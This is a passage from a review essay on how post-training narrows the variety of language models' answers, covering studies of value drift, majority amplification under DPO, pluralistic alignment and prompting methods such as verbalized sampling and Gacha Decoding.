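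Base and tuned models got different prompts in those comparisons, so the team also kept the prompt fixed and added a growing fraction of the tuning update to the base model's weights. For Qwen2.5, the error rose steadily from 0.20 with none of the update to 0.46 with all of it. Further pretraining on code, without instructions, did not increase the error. These results support the view that collapse builds up over several stages of tuning, though failing to simulate a coin is a different problem from always giving the same advice.

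One weakness of written distributions is that they differ greatly between models. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models descriptions of travellers and asked for the probability of each traveller flying to each of 300 US airports, because repeatedly sampling single destinations wasn't feasible at the scale of their study. Each model's most likely destinations settled after a few repetitions, but Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters agreed on the most likely destination for only 30 percent of the descriptions.

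This result casts doubt on the claim that asking a model for a distribution recovers what it learned in pretraining. Models from one family presumably learned from similar text, so their answers should be similar if the claim holds in general. State names may be an easy case, because one can count how often each name appears. Nobody has an equivalent count for a particular traveller's choice of airport, and Huang and colleagues had no human data to show which model was closer to human choices.

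### Leaving the choice to dice

If models can list options but can't choose among them at random, a program can choose for them. *Gacha Decoding* does this with a method of the same name. The model first decides which questions will shape its answer. For the nurse's dilemma, these might be whom to tell and when. The model lists at least 24 options for the first question, an external random-number generator picks one, and the model lists options for the next question given that choice. After the last pick, the model writes an answer that fits all the picks.

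On chat, this raised Claude Opus 4.8's effective number of answers to 13.1, compared with 7.9 for plain lists and 1.8 for direct requests. The share of answers that met the quality standard fell from 95 percent with direct requests to 80 percent. In a separate run with 128 answers per prompt, Geng and colleagues let the model choose from its own lists without the generator, and the score fell from 10.6 to 5.3. The options were the same kind as before, so the loss came from the model's tendency to choose options near the middle of each list.

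The generator gives every listed option the same chance of being chosen, however rare or unpopular it is. That suits someone who wants many story ideas. But this method can't restore the proportions found in the base model or among the raters, so a fringe position would appear as often as a common one if the model listed both.

Character names provide a simpler test of the same idea. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The models wrote stories with blanks for the names and then proposed five sets of names with probabilities, from which a program drew one. This cut the chance that two random characters shared a name by 89 percent on average. When the models filled the blanks without proposing five sets, the method worked much less well, and Elara remained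 the most common name in 8 of 19 models. Banning each model's 20 most common names suppressed them, but new ones took their place, including Hemlock, which one model gave to 44 characters.

### Turning off the reasoning in Olmo 3

These results conflict with Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion from the Olmo 3 checkpoints that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". Their experiment is narrower than that claim. The Think models reason in writing before they answer, and this format might itself have made their answers alike. To check, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section so that each Think checkpoint answered immediately, then measured the variety of its final answers.

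Semantic diversity hardly changed after SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning. It rose by 0.046 on stories and by 0.025 on IFEval, where the base model's score was 0.153 above the Think model's. Accuracy fell by 18 percent on GSM8K and by 32 percent on HumanEval. The reasoning format therefore did not make the answers alike. Mozo Quesada and colleagues similarly found that character names became no more varied when they turned reasoning on in four model families.

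Suppressing the reasoning doesn't change the request, so the model still has to give its single preferred answer. The experiment didn't test plain list requests or verbalized sampling, which changed the results substantially for Tulu-3 and the 2026 models. Karouzos and colleagues are probably right that the weights hold a narrow distribution over single answers, but the model may still be able to produce other answers under a different prompt. Asking the Olmo 3 checkpoints for lists on the same 15 tasks would show how far the claim holds.

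Prompting alone does not seem to bring out all the variety that a model's pretrained layers can supply. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) puts some of the base model's layers back into a tuned model, without further training. It then compares the restored models with the ordinary tuned models, using the same verbalized sampling prompt on questions with many correct answers. In all three model families, the restored models gave more varied answers and remained highly accurate.

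## Training studies of moral and political values

The causes of narrowing in jokes and stories may not carry over to questions about values. Few people mind which metaphor for time a model picks, but raters and developers may hold firm views on abortion or immigration. Studies of such questions also tend to merge a shift in a model's average position with a loss of spread around that position. Suppose a model answers a question about immigration many times, and we score support as +1, neutrality as 0 and opposition as −1. These invented results show how the two effects can come apart:

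| Model | Support / neutral / oppose | Average position | Effective number of stances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 / 60 / 20 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Shift only | 60 / 20 / 20 | +0.40 | 2.6 |
| Loss of spread only | 5 / 90 / 5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Both | 90 / 8 / 2 | +0.88 | 1.5 |

The collapse onto neutrality would show up in a diversity score but not in the average. However, the diversity score would be the same for the model that is nearly always neutral and the one that is nearly always supportive.

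### Following stances through training

In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They drew 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion and the death penalty, from the PRISM prompts. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and found 92 percent agreement. The team averaged the probabilities over the 50 questions on each topic.

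That averaging hides much of the spread. A model that always supports half of the immigration proposals and always opposes the rest gets the same profile as a model whose answers to each proposal vary. *Value Drifts* is therefore mainly evidence about shifts in the average.

SFT produced large shifts, and their direction depended on the examples. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9 percent of the training steps. With Alpaca, the neutral share barely changed and support rose by 15 points. Among the examples related to the 11 topics, 72 percent of WildChat's were neutral and 67 percent of Alpaca's were supportive, so each model moved towards its data, as expected from the SFT loss. This agrees with the Olmo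 3 checkpoints, where most of the loss of variety on PRISM also occurred during SFT.

"Neutral" answers, however, include both refusals, which present no moral views, and balanced discussions, which can present several in one answer. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62 percent were refusals and 38 percent were balanced discussions.

Bhatia and colleagues next trained these models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO is a relative of DPO that needs no reference model and mostly stops adjusting the model once the chosen answer leads the rejected one by a set margin. They conclude that preference optimization causes "minimal to no value drift", but not all of their UltraFeedback results fit this. PPO raised support for climate action by 20 points and SimPO by 27, which is more than SFT on Alpaca had added on immigration.

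On abortion, DPO instead lowered the neutral share of answers by 13 points and raised support by 7 and opposition by 6. The average position hardly moved, but the stances became more spread out.

### Whether to blame the annotators

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally small drift to the preference pairs. In both datasets, the chosen and rejected answers usually take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. To test this, the team had a Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. The supportive answer was always chosen in one version of the data and always rejected in the other. The table gives the results on abortion, in percentage points, for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

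| Method | Change in support when pairs favour support | Change in opposition when pairs favour opposition |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | −1 | +1 |
| DPO | +84 | +90 |
| SimPO | +43 | 0 |

DPO could move this mostly neutral model almost entirely to either side. The effect was extreme on abortion, but on immigration DPO still raised support by 53 points or opposition by 46.

The researchers credit the KL penalty for PPO's stability, which can't be the whole explanation. After SFT on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 54 points, compared with 31 for DPO. (The paper prints identical shifts for Llama and Qwen after Alpaca, probably by mistake, so it is unclear which model these figures describe.)

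These results weaken the claim that annotators cause diversity collapse, at least in the stances that models take. Annotators can't do much to favour one position if they seldom choose between opposed ones. But the small drift doesn't show that annotators are even-handed, because the common datasets hardly test this. It also doesn't rule out that annotators prefer familiar wording, which could narrow the style of answers without changing their stance.

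Raters may also have had an earlier influence, for example through the models that wrote Olmo 3's SFT examples. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 with human feedback, so WildChat's many refusals may reflect what earlier raters preferred or were told to reward.

### Mixing two groups' opinions

The constructed pairs in *Value Drifts* were one-sided, so there was no minority view to lose. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on mixtures of views. They used US opinion survey questions for which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. The comparisons were between Democrats and Republicans, between college graduates and people with at most a high-school education, and between evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

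For each pair of groups, the team reworded half of the questions in 25 ways for training and held out the other half. They made eleven training mixtures, varying one group's share of the answers from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. They then trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters along five paths. All paths began with SFT, and any stage before the last used an even mixture.

To score a model, the researchers took its most probable option on each question and counted how often it matched each group's most common answer. If 60 percent of the training answers are Democratic and the model matches Democrats on 75 percent of the questions where it matches either party, the amplification is 15 points. The table averages the results over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight uneven mixtures that included both groups. The highest possible average is 25 points.

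| Training path | Questions covered by training | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

Amplification was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, groups and path on covered questions, but in only two on questions not covered. The negative values on uncovered questions mean that the models still leaned towards the larger group, but by less than its share of the data. This lean levelled off once that share passed about 70 percent.

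### Does this confirm the amplification formula?

With β = 0.1, the value used for DPO here, the majority-amplification formula turns a 60/40 split into 98/2. After DPO on a 60/40 mixture, Llama's answers agreed with Democrats on 75 percent of the covered party questions. The two figures aren't comparable, because the formula gives the probability of an answer to one question, while the agreement score is the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is the Democratic one. A model that reproduced the 60/40 split on every question would score 100 percent, because the Democratic answer would always be the most probable. A score above 60 therefore doesn't prove that training exaggerated the probabilities, but it does show what a user would get from a model that always gives its most probable answer.

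Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with full answer distributions. Amplification shrank on every path, most after SFT alone, but remained positive. This version of the score can also show amplification where there is none, because it measures how close the model's answers are to each group's survey answers. If 60 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans say yes, a model that faithfully learned a 60/40 mixture would say yes 60 percent of the time, match the Democrats exactly and again score 100 percent.

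The study's confidence measure is more informative about spread. It is 0 when all options are equally probable and 1 when the model puts all the probability on one. With an even mixture, average confidence on covered questions was below 0.25 after SFT alone and about 0.7 after SFT and DPO. On a question with two options, 0.7 corresponds to a split of about 95/5. After DPO, the models still favored each group's answer on roughly half of the questions, but they put nearly all the probability on the answer they favored, so spread fell with almost no shift.

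Small accidental imbalances on individual questions could account for much of the confidence. The formula leaves the odds where SFT put them only when preferences are evenly divided, and the 25 versions of a question can't divide evenly because 25 is odd. If 14 versions favour one answer and 11 the other, the formula with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference gives the two answers probabilities of 92% and 8%. Comparing each question's own split with the model's probabilities would test this explanation.

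DPO followed by GRPO had the lowest amplification, but it didn't preserve variety. Its confidence was the highest of any path, above 0.9 with an even mixture. When a model gives the same answer in all eight attempts, GRPO has almost no differences in reward to learn from, which Liu and colleagues suggest is why this last stage changed so little. GRPO ran without a KL penalty, so the optimal policy would have given the majority's answer every time, but training evidently ended far from that optimum.

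The formula better predicts what happens to a model that already favours one side. The team gave Llama one-sided SFT on the party questions, then trained it further on an even mixture. DPO left the model close to its existing preference, as expected if equal rewards preserve the reference model's odds. A second round of SFT brought even the most partisan versions back to about equal agreement with the two parties.

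A partisan lean can also spread from one model to another through training data that contains no opinions. The researchers had models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three tests, including school mathematics, and fine-tuned smaller models on the answers. In surveys, the smaller models then leaned, on average, towards the side of the model that wrote their training answers. Developers who remove political questions from an SFT dataset may therefore still pass on the views of the model that wrote it, though this experiment measured only the direction of those views, not their variety.

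### Moral concepts inside the models

If training narrows the positions a model expresses, it might also erase the moral distinctions behind them. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for those distinctions in seven base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and in their instruction-tuned versions. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

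For each foundation, the researchers computed a direction in a model's activation space by averaging its activations over short scenarios about that concern and subtracting the average for other scenarios. They then measured how far Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation lay along each direction. In all seven base models, posts about each of the five foundations scored higher on the matching direction than a baseline of scenarios about ordinary social conventions. Some of the separations were modest. The researchers give a lower bound of a 55 percent chance that a relevant post outscores a baseline item, where 50 percent would mean no separation.

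Tuning increased the separation for care in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and for sanctity in Mistral, but reduced all five separations in the smallest Qwen2.5 model. Yu and colleagues also added the directions to the models' activations while the models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 cases, the ratings rose or fell roughly in proportion to the amount added, so the directions affect the models' answers.

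None of this shows that a tuned model still holds or expresses several moral views. A model could tell the nurse to report her colleague's error every time and still distinguish loyalty from care. It would need that distinction to explain why loyalty shouldn't decide the matter. A model could also recognize that a post is about loyalty without ever giving advice based on loyalty.

The steering results don't close this gap, because the researchers changed the model's activations directly, which ordinary users don't do. The study does make it less likely that tuning narrows moral answers by deleting the concepts. Tuning more probably narrows them by changing which concepts have the most influence when the model writes an answer.

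### Fixed options and small models

Controlled training can show that a difference in data or method causes a difference in answers, because the researchers choose what to change. Researchers can seldom show this with released checkpoints. But the mixture experiments can't measure a loss of diversity relative to the base model. Before SFT, the three base models chose the first option listed on at least 94.9 percent of the questions, because they hadn't been trained on the answer format. Liu and colleagues rightly don't treat those choices as values.

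Fixed options also leave out reasons. If a survey offered four choices for what the nurse should do, two models that both recommended a report would count as identical, even if one gave concern for patients as its reason and the other gave hospital rules. *Value Drifts* collected free-text answers but classified only their stance. Five answers per question will also probably miss a view that a model gives 10 percent of the time.

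Both training studies used models with at most 8 billion parameters. In story writing, larger assistants generally lost more variety, but nobody seems to have checked whether this also happens with moral advice. An open model with published checkpoints would be enough to start. Researchers could collect fifty free-text answers to each contested question at every training stage and label the judgment and main reason in each answer. They could then report the average position and the spread separately for every question.

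## Tests of whether prompts bring back moral views

Bringing back moral variety can mean several things, and a model can succeed at one while failing at the others. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of pluralism. A model has distributional pluralism if its answers to a question divide in the same proportions as those of a chosen population. It has Overton pluralism if it sets out all the reasonable answers, which it can do in a single reply. (The Overton window is the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time.) It has steerable pluralism if it faithfully answers from a particular perspective on request.

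Suppose that nurses divide 40/30/20/10 over the four options in the wrong-dose case, and that all four are reasonable. Each of these invented models has only one kind of pluralism:

| Answer to a plain request | Answer when asked to put loyalty first | Kind of pluralism |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation, varying in the proportions 40/30/20/10 | The same mixture | Distributional |
| All four options with reasons, every time | All four options again | Overton |
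| Always to report the error | To keep it private | Steerable |

All three kinds have drawbacks. A model that matches a population's views will repeat the harmful ones as often as people hold them. A list of reasonable views can make a fringe position look as well supported as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, but add that language models struggle with this. Steering a model toward a group's views can reduce the group to a stereotype. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a changed answer doesn't show that the model has represented the requested view faithfully. For example, a model that now mentions loyalty but still recommends a report has changed its answer without adopting the requested view.

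None of these definitions refers to the base model. To show that a prompt restores views that training suppressed, researchers would also need to measure the model before that training, but several of the studies below only compare finished models with people.

### One balanced answer in place of several

Some of the variety lost across answers may reappear within each answer. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version. Each model answered each of 434 short questions on controversial topics five times, and GPT-4 classified the answers as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no. The chat model mostly presented both sides, gave much more consistent answers when a question was repeated, and wrote about eleven times as much. Lake and colleagues conclude that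 the chat model combines in one answer the views that the base model spreads over several.

They also looked for useful content that the chat model had dropped. GPT-4 rated how much of each base model answer the chat model's answer covered, and how helpful the base model answer was. The base model answers with content missing from the chat model's answers were mostly unhelpful.

This is limited evidence about moral views. The test used a separate set of 50 questions, many of them requests for suggestions or general advice. GPT-4 is itself a tuned assistant and may rate unusual views as unhelpful. Covering both sides of a yes-or-no question can also leave a lot out. A nurse who reads the case for and against reporting the error may never learn that she could give her colleague a day to come forward. A neutral tone doesn't guarantee broad coverage either. According to *Coordinates of Capability*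 (2026), Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models covering more viewpoints tended to be less politically neutral.

Prompting alone can produce part of the change. When Lake and colleagues put three example answers in an assistant's style before each question, the base model's answers became longer, more helpful and more alike.

### Verdicts and reasons in everyday dilemmas

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared models' verdicts and reasons with people's. It used posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and commenters judge whether the poster behaved acceptably. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the posts to make them harder for models to recognize, and the researchers kept only those it never traced back to the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, about 32 each. Ten models then judged every dilemma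 as many times as people had, giving a short reason each time.

The error on each dilemma was the difference between the share of commenters who called the behavior acceptable and the share of a model's answers that did. It averaged about 25 percentage points for the GPT models and 22 for a panel that combined all ten models. On the dilemmas that divided commenters most evenly, these figures rose to about 34 and 30. Models asked to answer as a Reddit user of a given age and gender did no better than the plain GPT models.

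Some of the rise in error on divisive dilemmas is automatic. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would be off by 5 points if 95 percent of people agreed and by 45 points if 55 percent did. The dilemmas are spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent agreement, so this model's average error would be about 25 points, the same as the GPT models'. On the most divisive dilemmas, though, the GPT models had less error than any single fixed verdict would give, so they must have varied their verdicts somewhat.

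To compare the models' reasons with people's, Russo and colleagues used a classifier that extracts values from text. It found 3,783 different expressions, which clustering and five human annotators reduced to a taxonomy of 60 values. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2 percent of theirs. Nine values appeared in both top tens, but they made up a much larger share of the models' mentions. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's.

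Within single dilemmas, the difference was smaller. On a scale from 0 to 1, the entropy of the values cited averaged 0.46 for models and 0.57 for people. One possible explanation is that models cite autonomy and care in case after case, whereas people more often pick a value that suits the particular case. Writing style may also contribute, since the prompt told the models to be impartial evaluators and explain themselves concisely, while the commenters wrote however they liked. The study did not test base models, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap came from post-training.

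Russo and colleagues then tried to close the gap with a prompting method called Dynamic Moral Profiling. It works in four steps:

1. Count how often people cite each of the 60 values, overall and for each topic.
2. Draw a separate set of values for each answer, with each value's chance of selection based on those counts.
3. Give the values weights and put them in the prompt.
4. Ask the model to judge the dilemma by those values.

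The average error in verdicts fell from 22 points to 8, which the paper reports as a 64.3 percent improvement in alignment. On dilemmas with little agreement, it fell from 31 points to 5. The ten most common values now made up 51.3 percent of mentions, and entropy rose from 0.46 to 0.52, closing slightly more than half of the gap to people's entropy of 0.57. This is a 13.1 percent increase relative to the starting entropy, so it isn't directly comparable to the 64.3 percent improvement in verdicts.

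The greater variety of values is unsurprising, because the prompt supplied them. The verdicts are more informative, because the prompt didn't include how people had divided on the dilemma, and the model had to infer what each set of values implied. Random variation in the prompts probably doesn't explain the improvement, because sets drawn in the same way from six broad moral foundations didn't help. The models can evidently judge by values they seldom mention unprompted, which is a form of steerability, but the proportions came from the human data and the random draws.

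### The option to flip a coin

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked eight models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, using scenarios from earlier studies with people. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Across 14 scenarios, people picked the less popular patient in 17.3 percent of responses, while the models did so in 0.2 to 6.2 percent.

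When given the option to flip a coin, people used it across most scenarios, but the models rarely did, with Claude 3.5 Haiku a partial exception. The researchers also tried replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The wording mattered for some models, but all of them still chose a patient in most cases. Allowing the models to be undecided therefore did not make them as indecisive as people.

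Fine-tuning had more effect. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on another 10 from each person. The models had never chosen to flip a coin before the training, but they did so fairly often afterwards. But more than 60 percent of their coin flips were on decisions where the person had chosen a patient, and they chose a patient in more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped. The researchers conclude that the models are poorly calibrated about when to be undecided.

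Those figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. If people flipped a coin on a quarter of their decisions and a model flipped one on a random quarter, 75 percent of the model's flips would fall where the person had chosen a patient, and the model would miss 75 percent of the person's flips. Individual decisions are also hard to predict. When the coin was an option, the best fine-tuned language model correctly predicted 65.8 percent of decisions, about the same as a small neural network trained only on these decisions.

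### Asking a one-sided model for the other side

Dierking and colleagues, whose one-sided training quickly narrowed the models' default answers, also asked the trained models to answer from the opposite side. Each question described an everyday decision with two reasonable options, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it flexible. The questions covered six cultural dimensions, and the team trained one copy of a model towards each side of each dimension. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the matching option for both sides when told to follow them in turn.

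In a separate recognition test, the model was given a description of one side's principle and asked which option expressed it. The test was meant to distinguish a model that can't tell what the other side would choose from one that can tell but doesn't choose it. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1 on questions outside the training data, averaged over the twelve runs.

| Stage | Chooses the trained side by default | Recognizes both sides | Follows both sides |
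|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 76% | 88% |
| After one-sided SFT | 100% | 11% | 0.9% |
| After added recognition training | 90% | 94% | 95% |

With DPO, steerability depended on the strength of the KL penalty. GPT-4.1 mini showed near-total default collapse at every strength tested. At β = 2, the strongest penalty, the model could still be prompted to take either side on more than 80 percent of questions, so training had mainly narrowed its default answers. At β = 0.05, steerability fell below 25 percent.

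RLHF on Llama-3.1 gave less consistent results. By default, the model chose the trained side only 52 percent of the time at β = 0.2, but about 90 percent of the time at β = 0.02. Steerability declined during training at every β, and it declined faster at low β, where the penalty was weaker. In free-text answers, however, the models trained with a strong penalty ended up the least steerable, even though their defaults had moved the least. At β = 0.1, nearly a third of the free-text answers were malformed, so training may have damaged the models more generally.

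The multiple-choice results overstate what the SFT models lost. When Llama-3.1 was asked to argue for the untrained side in free text, a language model judge rated its answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 fully supports the requested side. The average rating fell from 6.28 before training to 5.12 after it. The trained model could still lean towards the requested side in prose, although it almost never picked that side's option from a list. All the training used multiple-choice questions, so part of the loss may be specific to that format. The free-text test is closer to what happens when a nurse asks for advice in her own words.

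The recovery in the last row of the table required more training, not just a better prompt. In that training, the model only had to identify which option matched a stated view, yet this restored steerability and mostly preserved the default. SFT therefore hadn't erased what the model needed to take the other side. Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so the model may have transferred a skill between two closely related tasks. In their test on US political survey questions, one-sided SFT lowered steerability from 46 to 31 percent while recognition rose from 13 to 33 percent, which also weakens the evidence for a link between the two abilities.

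The same team also tried to control the default itself by adding a penalty to RLHF when the mix of views in a model's answers departs from a target that the developer chooses. In theory, the share of each view s becomes

$$p(s)\;\propto\;p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{1-a}\,q(s)^{a}$$

where q is the target mix and a, between 0 and 1, rises with the strength of the penalty. If ordinary RLHF gives 98/2, the target is 60/40 and a is 0.5, the result is about 90/10. In practice, the team applied the target to the mix of views across many questions, because estimating the mix for each question would take too many samples. A model could therefore meet the target while giving every nurse in this situation the same advice. In two preliminary experiments, the method moved the mix closer to its target while training raised the reward on a different value.

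### Reporting a view and advising from it

Verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers with probabilities, is an obvious prompt to try on moral questions, but its best-known tests involve creative writing and questions with many correct answers. The closest evidence on values seems to be a survey experiment by Jang and colleagues, who had GPT-4o estimate how Americans answered 100 opinion questions. In one method, the model answered each question as 100 people with different demographic profiles, and the researchers pooled the answers. In another, it stated the whole distribution at once. The average error, measured by total variation distance, was 0.46 for the pooled answers and 0.22 for the stated distribution. Verbalized sampling did about as well as the stated distribution, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

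This gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it also appears in simpler tasks. Here, the model answered from a demographic profile, but in 57 percent of the profile-question pairs that the team repeated, it gave the same answer all 50 times. People who share a race, sex, age, education, income and party often disagree, though any one of them might answer the same way each time. Shuffling the options and rewording the questions reduced the pooled answers' error relative to the survey by 21 percent, but the added variety comes from these changes and not from different values.

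An accurate description of public opinion doesn't establish what a model would advise. Suppose a tuned model tells 98 of 100 nurses to report the error, but can list the four options at 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent when asked for a distribution. The next nurse who asks what to do will probably still be told to report it. The percentages are also ambiguous, since they could refer to the share of nurses who hold each view, how often the model would give each answer, or how likely each answer is to be right.

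A program that drew from the list at random would vary the advice without changing the model's default, but each nurse would receive one recommendation, perhaps without knowing that other nurses received different ones. Russo and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their method, which assumes that people ask repeatedly, although they often read only one reply. They suggest combining several moral perspectives in a single answer.

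For some purposes, a report of the views is enough. A nurse who wants to make up her own mind is better served by four options, with the reasons and support for each, than by one recommendation drawn at random. A hospital committee drafting a policy on errors might use the list to find objections it had overlooked. Both need a list that includes the important views, explains them fairly and doesn't misstate their support, but they don't need the model to favor the minority's view or recommend it unprompted. Models cite a narrow range of values, which is a reason for caution about relying on such lists.

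Relying on reports is harder to justify when people don't know to ask for one. Someone who types a plain question gets the default answer, so thousands of people who do this may all get the same advice. To test whether verbalized sampling changes that advice, researchers could give a model the Reddit dilemmas, ask for a list of views with probabilities, and then ask what the person should do. They could compare these final recommendations with those from a plain request and with the answers of an earlier checkpoint. This would show whether the prompt had changed the advice or only the list.

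A report is also not enough when a system has to act. If two patients need the same kidney, a model can describe the case for each, but only one can receive it.
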